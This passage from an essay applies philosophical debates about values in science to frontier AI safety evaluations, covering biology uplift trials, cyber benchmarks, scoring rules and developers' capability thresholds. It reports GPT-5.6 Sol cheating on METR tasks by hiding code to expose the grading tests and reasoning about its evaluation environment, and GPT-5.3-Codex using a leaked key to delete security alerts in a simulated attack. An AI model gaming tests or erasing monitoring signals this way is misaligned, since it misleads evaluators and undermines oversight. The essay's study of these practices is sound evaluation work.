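The philosopher Gregor Betz offers another way for evaluators without reliable probabilities to avoid giving a verdict. He argues that they should avoid one because, in a democracy, accountable institutions should choose collective goals, and a handful of experts should not choose them by building their own values into the findings.

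Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, concedes to Rudner and Douglas that if scientists had to give policy makers plain claims, such as "dioxin causes cancer" or "dioxin is harmless below this dose", they would have to decide which risks of error to accept, and the evidence wouldn't be enough to settle that decision. But he denies that they have to give plain answers. They can instead report a range, run the analysis under several models or state what follows if someone accepts a given rate of error. They can also say only that an outcome is possible, or that they can't rule it out.

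On this argument, nobody has to choose between the pathologists' readings of the rat livers. A report could say that 10 nanograms a day raised the tumour rate by between 16 and 35 percentage points, depending on how pathologists classify doubtful tissue. Likewise, an evaluator could say that the study of 50 aided and 50 unaided novices can't distinguish a useless model from one that more than triples their success rate.

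Douglas applies Rudner's objection to statements of uncertainty. Such a statement may itself be wrong, and a scientist who calls it accurate enough has judged that the remaining doubt doesn't matter. Betz answers that this is true of some hedged claims but not all, because scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. His benchmark is facts that policy makers already rely on without question, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. These could in principle be false, but no sensible decision depends on that possibility. Betz thinks that if a hedged finding is as secure as these facts, its remaining uncertainty is irrelevant to policy.

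Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists barely understand a process and should perhaps say only that. In higher states, they may know whether a quantity will rise or fall, its order of magnitude or its range. In the highest, they can give a full probability distribution. Betz doesn't claim that the panel's reports always follow the guidance.

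Hedging answers the claim that evaluators must take sides whenever evidence is ambiguous, but hedged findings may not help a board decide which models to release. The statement "We have not been able to rule out that this model gives serious help with a biological weapon" is true beyond reasonable doubt of a great many models, including harmless ones that nobody has tested properly. A board that heard it about every model would have to release them all, withhold them all or find some other basis for choosing. Betz accepts that value-free advice might lead to worse decisions, or be so nuanced that policy makers ignore it, but he says that critics haven't supplied detailed evidence for this worry and that it needs investigating.

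### Earlier choices and coarse categories

Evaluators can also hedge only on choices that they have noticed and can still vary. Douglas's main contribution was to find such choices throughout a study, from the design of the experiment to the classification of each slide. Ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 possible analyses. A report that set out every one would be too long to read, so evaluators have to pick the choices that matter, which depends partly on what the reader stands to lose. There are other choices that evaluators can no longer vary by the time they write the report. For example, toxicologists who dosed 50 rats can't say what they would have found with 500.

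Betz grants that scientists may lack the time or ability to identify every uncertainty, but he regards this as a practical obstacle to an ideal worth approaching, not an objection to the ideal. That seems fair, since imperfect instruments are no reason to abandon accuracy. But an overlooked choice still affects the result, and a reader who believes the report states every uncertainty will trust it more than she should. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg takes a similar middle position on the design of learning algorithms. He argues that engineers have real epistemic reasons for many of their choices, but that acting on those reasons inevitably brings in other values.

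Katie Steele's objection concerns the final step, when scientists report their beliefs. Those beliefs may be complicated, but a scientific adviser usually has to report them on a scale that someone else has set. The IPCC, for instance, reserves "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, and calls those between 33% and 66% "about as likely as not". A climate scientist whose evidence supports something between 60% and 75% fits neither category. If she rounds up, readers may overreact, and if she rounds down, they may do too little. Steele argues that the scientist has to consider which of these would be worse, even if her values had no influence on her beliefs.

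*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, similarly argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" scientific claims for its readers.

An obvious response is to report "60% to 75%" and ignore the scale. If the reader accepts that, Steele's problem mostly disappears. It remains when an institution needs categories because it has attached actions to them. A capability threshold is a scale with two categories, reached and not reached, and evaluators may have to use it whatever their evidence looks like. A developer could add a third category for doubtful cases and say in advance what happens to models in it. That category would also have boundaries, though placing a model on the wrong side of one might do less damage.

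### Thresholds chosen for reliability

Most philosophers of science reject the value-free ideal, and Brown, in *For Values in Science*, judges that recent defences of it generally fail. Uygun Tunç and Tunç are among those who still defend the ideal. Unlike Jeffrey and Betz, they think scientists can accept unhedged hypotheses at a definite threshold without bringing in moral values.

Their case begins by answering the complaint that thresholds such as the 5% significance level are arbitrary, so something other than evidence must determine them. They consider what "arbitrary" could mean. A darts player who decides what counts as sharpshooting after seeing his score is being arbitrary, but scientists avoid this by fixing the threshold beforehand. Researchers also do not choose thresholds to suit their politics. Economists and psychologists use the same 5% level to test hypotheses that please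 liberals and those that please conservatives.

Thresholds differ between fields, which Douglas takes as a sign that fields differ in which errors they find acceptable. Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute it instead to differences in typical sample sizes and in the proportion of hypotheses that are true. To see why the proportion matters, suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses at the 5% level with studies that detect 80% of real effects. If 500 of the hypotheses are true, the field gets 400 correct discoveries and 25 false alarms, so about 6% of its announced discoveries are wrong. If only 100 are true, it gets 80 correct discoveries and 45 false alarms, so 36% are wrong. The second field therefore has a good reason, independent of any view about who gets hurt, to adopt a stricter level.

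Nobody can justify treating a p-value of 0.0499 as significant and one of 0.0501 as not. Uygun Tunç and Tunç compare this to asking exactly how many grains make a heap, a concept that is useful even though its boundary is vague. Moral values wouldn't make the threshold any sharper. A researcher who raised it to 9% because she feared missing a drug's side effects would then have to justify treating 0.0899 and 0.0901 differently. In their view, each field has a best threshold, at which it gains as many true discoveries for as few errors as its limits allow, and a convention only has to come close to it.

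They also see a use for a shared threshold. If one hypothesis passes at 1% and another only at 5%, a scientist who treats both as established for reasons unrelated to the evidence can no longer compare or combine the findings properly.

They argue that Douglas's alternative faces a dilemma over whether anything limits how far moral values may move a threshold. If nothing does, a scientist can lower the threshold until any claim passes. They cite Simmons and colleagues, who showed that lax control of errors could produce statistical "evidence" that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. If scientific standards set the limit, they say, Douglas's position turns back into the value-free ideal.

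The second half of this dilemma seems hasty. Scientific standards could limit the threshold to between 1% and 10%, and moral values could still settle the choice within that range.

*Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025) presents a later version of their argument, based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable procedure produced it. A scientist needs a procedure that rarely goes wrong over many cases, and a scientific community that catches its errors, rather than certainty in the case before her.

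This standard is more demanding than it may sound. The study of novices discussed earlier would detect a rise in success from 6% to 10% only about one time in ten. It would therefore report "no significant difference" about 90% of the time if the model has that effect, and 95% of the time if it has none. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should lower the probability of the effect only from 50% to about 49% after such a result. An evaluator needs no opinion about biological weapons to see that "we found no significant help" is almost no evidence here that the model doesn't help. Many misleading assurances of safety would fail on reliability alone.

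But to find the best threshold for a field, somebody has to say how many missed effects are worth one false alarm. Uygun Tunç and Tunç treat this as a balance between two scientific aims, discovery and accuracy, but those aims alone may not determine the ratio, particularly when a missed effect is a missed danger. The calculation also needs an estimate of how often hypotheses in the field are true, and there is little history for estimating how often new AI models are dangerous. Finally, long-run reliability offers limited reassurance to a board deciding about one model, because a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas a discipline can correct an error when somebody repeats the experiment.

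They would answer this last worry by saying that the board is asking a different question, which is how strong the evidence is and whether it is strong enough to act on, given what is at stake. Policy makers may reasonably act on weak evidence when waiting would be dangerous, just as engineers reasonably use Newton's mechanics while knowing that it is strictly false. Neither practice requires scientists to change what they accept. A board could therefore hold back a model that its evaluators haven't shown to be dangerous. This works if the directors understand that "not shown to be dangerous" is different from "safe", but the threshold itself doesn't ensure that they do.

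### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators had to turn this philosophical distinction into working procedures. By the early 1980s, both industry and campaigners were accusing federal agencies of letting policy preferences influence their estimates of cancer risk. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, responded with *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book.

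The committee divided the work into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment establishes what harm a substance could do and to whom. It has four parts: deciding whether the substance causes a given harm, working out how the harm varies with the dose, estimating how much people are exposed to, and combining these into a description of the risk. Risk management is the choice of what to do about the risk, in which an agency also considers cost, engineering, law and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two distinct in their thinking and in their documents. It did not want to move the assessors into a separate organisation, because assessors who lose touch with decision-makers may answer questions that the decision-makers are not asking.

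The Red Book is more cautious than its reputation suggests about whether risk assessment can be free of values. The committee recognised that assessors repeatedly face choices where the science supports several options, such as which curve to use when estimating the effects of a low dose from those of a high one. It said that choosing among these options may involve policy as well as science, and recommended that agencies write guidelines for the choices in advance and apply them uniformly. On the dioxin question, an assessor following a guideline that assumed no safe threshold would not have to weigh cancers against industry's costs, though the people who wrote the guideline might have done so.

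Thirteen years later, another committee of the same council questioned the sequence that many people had taken from the Red Book, in which analysts finish the science before officials consult the public. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the committee argued that a technically excellent analysis can be useless to the people who need it if it addresses the wrong harms. It called for officials, scientists and the people affected to deliberate together when defining the problem and again as results come in.

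Suppose 10 of a mine's 1,000 workers are killed in a decade. New machinery lets 500 workers dig the same amount of coal in the next decade, and 6 of them are killed. Deaths per ton have fallen by 40%, while each miner's chance of being killed has risen from 1% to 1.2%. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who talks only to the company might calculate deaths per ton and never think of the risk to each miner, which the miners could point out.

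Betz could reply that the analyst should report both, and the 1996 committee would presumably agree, but its point was that she has to learn from somebody that both are worth reporting. Deliberation of this kind can tell analysts what to measure, which assumptions to vary and which uncertainties trouble people most, without letting participants decide factual questions such as how many miners died. It therefore threatens the value-free ideal less than it first appears to, but it does challenge the idea that evaluators can work in isolation and hand over a finished product.

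### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models, including some that developers had not yet released. The institute's view of its own role resembles Jeffrey's view of the scientist's. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it said that its tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. The developer still decides whether to release the system.

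The institute has good reasons not to certify models as safe. It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it has none, and a government certificate would suggest that tests had ruled out every dangerous ability. The institute also has no legal power to stop a release, so a certificate would make it responsible for an outcome it couldn't control.

In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still had no power to license models, so the division of roles remained. But ministers had changed which harms it would look for, and that is a political choice however good the testing is. In one respect the separation worked as its defenders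 intend, because elected politicians made the choice openly and can answer for it, though the 1996 committee might have asked who else took part.

### What separation buys and what it costs

The most obvious benefit is that people who disagree about acceptable risk can use the same result. An official who would tolerate almost no risk and a developer who would tolerate much more can both use an estimate of "between 2% and 6%", but a verdict of "acceptably safe" is of little use to either unless they know whose standard the evaluators applied. This matters more when results pass between countries or rival companies, because readers are then unlikely to share the evaluators' values or even know what they are.

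Separating evidence from values also gives evaluators some protection from pressure. An evaluator who is asked only what she found can refuse to discuss whether a delay would hurt the company. Sterkenburg, drawing on the philosopher Ward, distinguishes the reasons that motivate a choice from those that would justify it. A politician may vote for better care of the elderly because he owns nursing homes, and his vote may still be justified. An evaluator may likewise hope that a model passes. If her report contains the counts, the methods and the range of uncertainty, others can check whether the evidence supports what she says, whatever she hoped. This is much harder if she has mixed in an unstated judgement about how much caution is needed.

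Fixing the standard in advance strengthens this protection and makes it easier to notice when somebody changes the standard.

This division causes a problem when everyone keeps strictly to their own side of it. Suppose a company's evaluators report that they found no serious help with biological weapons, within the limits of their tests. A government institute reports similar results and repeats that it doesn't certify models. The directors, who aren't biologists, note that neither group raised an alarm, and approve the release. Each group has described its own part accurately. But nobody has judged whether these tests, with these limits, were good enough for this decision, because the evaluators left that question to the board and the board thought the evaluators had answered it.

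In Jeffrey's scheme, the physician knows that she has to decide about the children, so the scheme doesn't create this gap by itself. But it depends on a decision-maker who understands the probability she receives and has thought about what she would do at different values of it. Directors who receive a hedged technical report a few days before a planned release may have done neither. A developer can ask someone to sign a statement that the evidence is sufficient for a particular use, and to say what standard they applied. That person will have to understand what the tests could have missed and make the value judgement that the evaluators were allowed to avoid.

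## Value choices inside frontier AI evaluations

Evaluators' choices affect what a test could miss. They choose which harm to look for, which task to use as a proxy for it, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, how to score its performance, how much statistical confidence to require, and how to report unclear results. On Douglas's view, some of these choices involve weighing the consequences of mistakes, while on Jeffrey and Betz's view, evaluators can report the alternatives and leave that weighing to their readers.

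Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way of finding such choices. They argue that a benchmark score by itself supports only a narrow claim about how a model would do on more questions of the same kind. That claim is safe if the test questions played no part in building the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough, though weaker conditions sometimes suffice. Any wider claim needs further assumptions, which they express as

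M(F) ∧ A → I

Researchers should state the inference they want to draw from the measured performance of a set of models, list the assumptions it requires, look for evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require something similar of AI developers, who would publish the assumptions behind their tests and have outside experts review the justifications.

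Somebody still has to decide when an assumption has enough support, which is where Rudner's argument applies.

### Choosing the harm

Before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI studied past cyber-attacks that had done severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI picked a benchmark for each skill. Its threat model treats "conventional" abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, separately. A small hospital more worried about ransomware than foreign spies might have studied different incidents.

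Anthropic concentrated on the largest harms when it tested Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model as of June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) divides chemical and biological risk partly by who receives the help. The CB-1 threshold covers people with a basic technical background who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers well-resourced teams developing new ones. Researchers outside the company also have to choose whose use of AI to study. Luca Righetti, who helped run a large laboratory trial with novices, argues in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that many critical threats will need harder studies, and that researchers should start piloting trials with experts.

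Evaluators can list the harms they did not test for, but they have no results to report for those harms. If ransomware is on the list, a board concerned about it learns only that another test is needed. Readers can therefore see which harms the evaluators chose to test, but they lack the results they would need to choose differently. The value-free ideal allows values to guide the choice of which harms to test.

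### Choosing a task to stand for it

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so evaluators use substitutes. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that AI models substantially helped novices who had up to 13 hours to work on biology problems on a computer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study. But when Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, AI made no significant difference to how many finished the core work.

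Choosing among these substitutes is mostly a factual matter, because evaluators want the one that best predicts success at the dangerous task. Reporting all three is better than reporting one. The pattern suggests that novices in a laboratory lack things that written answers don't easily supply, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But readers still have to decide how much weight to give each of the three conflicting results, and evaluators are better placed than company directors to make that technical judgement.

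Cost and time are non-epistemic influences on how developers evaluate models. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and developers had moved on to newer models by the time the results came out. Righetti says rigorous long studies don't fit commercial release schedules, and proposes a separate series of trials every six months or so. A developer that relies on question sets because they produce results within days is letting its schedule influence its method. This may be reasonable, but on Douglas's view the developer ought to consider what happens if the quicker method gives the wrong answer.

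### Drawing out the model's ability

A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or the evaluators may not have found a way to get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one class of software vulnerability. After other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

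To assess misuse risk, evaluators need only be better at finding what a model can do than the people who might misuse it. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they can match a state with specialist staff and a large budget. How much effort is enough therefore depends on which attackers the developer wants to protect against.

European Union law requires regulatory measures to be proportionate. A measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* applies these conditions to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the code that contains the planted flaw, so failure is reassuring but success shows little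 about whether the model could find flaws unaided. BountyBench resembles expert work more closely and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive.

A regulator could require the test that takes the least effort first, and the others only if the model does well. This saves effort on weak models, but somebody still has to decide when to stop. The European precautionary principle favours continuing until evaluators are adequately confident in their estimate. That again leaves open how much confidence is adequate, and the article concludes that the final balance needs "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". Evaluators can report how many hours they spent, which tools they gave the model and how many attempts they allowed, but not what another month would have uncovered. Readers have to decide whether to trust the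 effort without that information.

Reporting alternatives works better when the choice is which version of a model to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a version that refuses nothing from the version with safeguards that the public will use. Results for the first indicate what a thief or a successful jailbreaker could get, and results for the second indicate how well the safeguards hold. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses dangerous requests may be safe to offer through a monitored service, but its developer shouldn't publish the weights. Publishing them might be fine if the model had no dangerous abilities. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely tested both versions. An evaluator who tests both can report the two results briefly, without having to decide which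 kind of release the board should care about.

### Scoring the runs

Developers also choose what counts as success. On one OpenAI test of hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer fully in 30% of cases, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss it. Douglas calls this kind of influence an indirect role for values.

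In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 56% of the time. This rule makes sense if attackers can keep trying, but if the first failed attempt would alert the defenders, the 5% figure is more informative. For another benchmark, meant to capture consistency, OpenAI instead uses the average success rate over three attempts.

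If a developer publishes the result of every run, readers can apply whichever scoring rule they prefer, which largely removes the evaluator's value judgement from the score. METR came close to doing this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results show how much a score can depend on the rule.

METR (2026) measures a model's "50% time horizon" on software tasks, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length means METR's estimate of how long a person would take, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

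GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In June 2026 it published three estimates:

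| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating matters so much because it can move a group of long tasks across the 50% success line. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours, and solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the four attempts are discarded, the model has three successes out of six, which puts its horizon at exactly 20 hours.

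METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to more than five working years. The 11.3-hour figure, which looks the most credible, is based on the assumption that the model couldn't have done the tasks it cheated on, and we don't know how often that was true. That figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, and below Anthropic's later Mythos model.

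The best rule for scoring cheating depends partly on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Someone who wants to know whether the model can replace a programmer should count cheating as failure, because the model didn't do the work. The choice is less clear when the question is whether the model can get past obstacles that people have put in its way, as in a hacking test, because breaking the rules is relevant to that ability. OpenAI faced this problem when GPT-5.3-Codex, in a simulated attack, found a key that its testers had accidentally left in a log and used it to delete the security alerts against it. OpenAI fixed the mistake and tested the model again, but it also described the behaviour as "realistic but unintended tradecraft".

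By publishing all three estimates, METR did not have to choose a rule for its readers. But it also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. Readers who rely on the conclusion have to trust how METR weighed that evidence. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review was informally understood to cover only confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public material.

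METR also found the cheating reassuring in one respect. Because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring had caught related incidents, METR thought worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since the model could have learned to hide them. This position is coherent, but it means a board can't tell from the number of detected faults alone whether to be more or less worried.

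### Two readings of one trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main outcome was how many people in each group finished the three core tasks.

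Four of the 77 participants with AI models finished (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of those with AI models and 18.8% of those without would finish. They later calculated that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

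The researchers then pooled the results for all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI access would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). They put the probability that the effect was positive at 85.5%. Participants with AI access also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

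The trial did not prove that AI models help novices to build viruses. The main comparison went slightly the other way, and the pooled interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The trial did not rule out substantial help either, since a doubling lies comfortably inside both intervals. Readers can accept both findings and still disagree about who has to prove what. A reader who wants proof that the models help is likely to favour release, while one who wants substantial help ruled out is likely to want more safeguards.

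The trial's interval ends at 2.62, which still gives some reassurance to a reader who would act only on a fivefold effect. In a companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated an effect of that size in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The reassurance applies only to novices using the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

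Hong and colleagues give the estimates, the intervals and the chances of missing a real effect, so both readers can apply their own standards, as Betz recommends. But the results still depend on some choices, such as which participants to count. Hong and colleagues reported two analyses of the cell culture task. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with AI access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). At the customary 5% level, only the second difference is significant. The first analysis shows what happens when people receive access, while the second covers only those who persist, which may be closer to the behaviour of someone determined to do harm.

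According to the trial's abstract, the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This accurately describes the 153 participants, but a director who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the true effect is small, which the trial was too weak to establish.

### Three hundred clean runs

Evaluators need a statistical standard even when a model gets a perfect score. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it leaves its authorised workspace in no more than 1.2% of runs. Evaluators carry out 300 independent runs, and the model never leaves.

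If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, the evaluators set this expression equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

For 99% confidence they set it equal to 1%:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/300) ≈ 1.5%

On the same 300 runs, the model therefore meets the 1.2% limit at 95% confidence but not at 99%. If a criterion sets a limit of "no more than 1.2%" without giving a confidence level, whoever does the calculation has to choose one.

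The evaluators can avoid making that choice by reporting that a model which failed exactly 1.2% of the time would still have a 2.7% chance of producing 300 clean runs. Directors who accept a 5% chance of being misled in this way will pass the model, but those who accept only 1% won't. This leaves the whole value judgement to the board, much as Jeffrey wanted. The board could also pay for more testing, since 382 clean runs would satisfy the stricter directors, but it would then have to decide whether the extra runs were worth the time.

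All this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the evaluators repeated 30 prompts ten times each, and the model always behaved the same way on the same prompt, they have only 30 independent observations, and the 95% limit is about 9.5%, not 1.0%. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, neither a higher confidence level nor more clean runs will show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Evaluators who report "1.0% with 95% confidence" should say what they did to rule out these problems, which could easily matter more than the choice between 95% and 99%.

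### Acting on results that stay unclear

OpenAI's framework has a High threshold for cybersecurity, below the Critical one. A model meets it if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. In this kind of precautionary classification, the developer applies the safeguards for a dangerous ability because it can't rule the ability out.

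"Can't rule out" would be useless as a standard if it applied to every model. OpenAI made it more specific by setting "canary" thresholds on its three benchmarks. It reasoned that a High model would pass all three, so a model that fails any of them isn't High. Passing all three doesn't show that a model is High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For instance, the simulated networks have no active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

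Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on what OpenAI called operational consistency. On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs in 102, which could easily be chance. The models differed much more in the simulated attacks, where the older one passed eight of 15 scenarios and the newer one passed 12. OpenAI says its safety advisers and leadership also consider other evidence, but a threshold on a noisy test can still separate two models that perform almost equally on it.

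Setting a canary threshold also involves a trade-off between two kinds of error, because a lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also place safeguards on more harmless ones. Under the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, people who frequently use its riskier functions have to verify their identity, and OpenAI sends some requests to a less capable model. If the model doesn't actually have High capability, these measures burden legitimate security researchers unnecessarily.

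OpenAI published the scores, admitted the doubt and adopted a cautious policy without claiming to believe more than it knew, so a defender of the value-free ideal could cite this case as a success. Like Jeffrey's skater, OpenAI acted on a hypothesis without accepting it. But the label "High" doesn't show whether it expresses a belief or a policy. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the model as the first that "hits 'high'". *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, called High "a conservative deployment posture" and noted that the model had completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's own harder benchmark.

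Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 used different defaults for its two weapons thresholds. For CB-1, the company found it difficult to be fully confident either way, and it classified the model as having CB-1 abilities "by default" unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. To cross the CB-2 threshold, a model has to be able to "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

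The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams produced them in 16 hours. These results are striking, but the evidence is thin, because non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five if rankings were random. All six teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

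On the other side, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans despite having noticed their flaws. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, all five teams' plans proved to have critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to good test scores because, in its experience, AI models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. That reason is epistemic, but it favours the less alarming answer. Anthropic placed the model "near the border", so it might well have chosen the other label if it had asked whether it could rule out CB-2, as OpenAI did for High.

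Anthropic nevertheless thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This doesn't contradict its verdict on CB-2, because speeding up experts is different from replacing them. But speeding up experts can add more danger than replacing them. To use invented numbers, suppose a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 4% for each of ten expert teams, and gives one team without an expert a 4% chance where it had none. The help to the experts adds 0.2 expected successes and the substitution adds 0.04, but a threshold defined by substitution would count only the 0.04.

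The label mattered less than it might have because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. It restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with classifiers that block advanced biological research, to the general public. It described the remaining risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low but significantly uncertain, and higher than for any previous model. In September 2026, Anthropic again judged that an updated model, Mythos 5.1, reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

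Because Anthropic set out the evidence on both sides, an outside biologist can disagree with its verdict and explain why, but she can't change it. Under Anthropic's procedure, its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Jeffrey's physician and vet could each act on the probability that the scientist gave them. Most readers of a system card have no decision to make, so reporting the alternatives lets them see the value judgement but still leaves Anthropic to make it.

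## What developers' written criteria weigh, and who applies them

Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in May 2026, the month before it reported that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold. Its stated aim, in the changelog of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was "to better track the threat model of concern". An earlier threshold for weapons development, from March 2025, applied to models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Under the 2026 wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for scarce experts. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is much closer to the 2025 description than to the 2026 one.

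The two definitions also describe different users, so Mythos 5 might not have crossed the older threshold. Nothing shows that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model. But a biologist who accepted every measurement in the system card could have chosen either label, depending on which definition Anthropic gave her.

### Harms inside and outside the frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating the training of their successors. The fourth covers AI that automates research. None covers cyber-attacks, which OpenAI tracks alongside biological and chemical threats and AI self-improvement. A model that was highly capable only at cyber-attacks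 could therefore cross OpenAI's thresholds and none of Anthropic's, though Anthropic could still restrict it under other policies.

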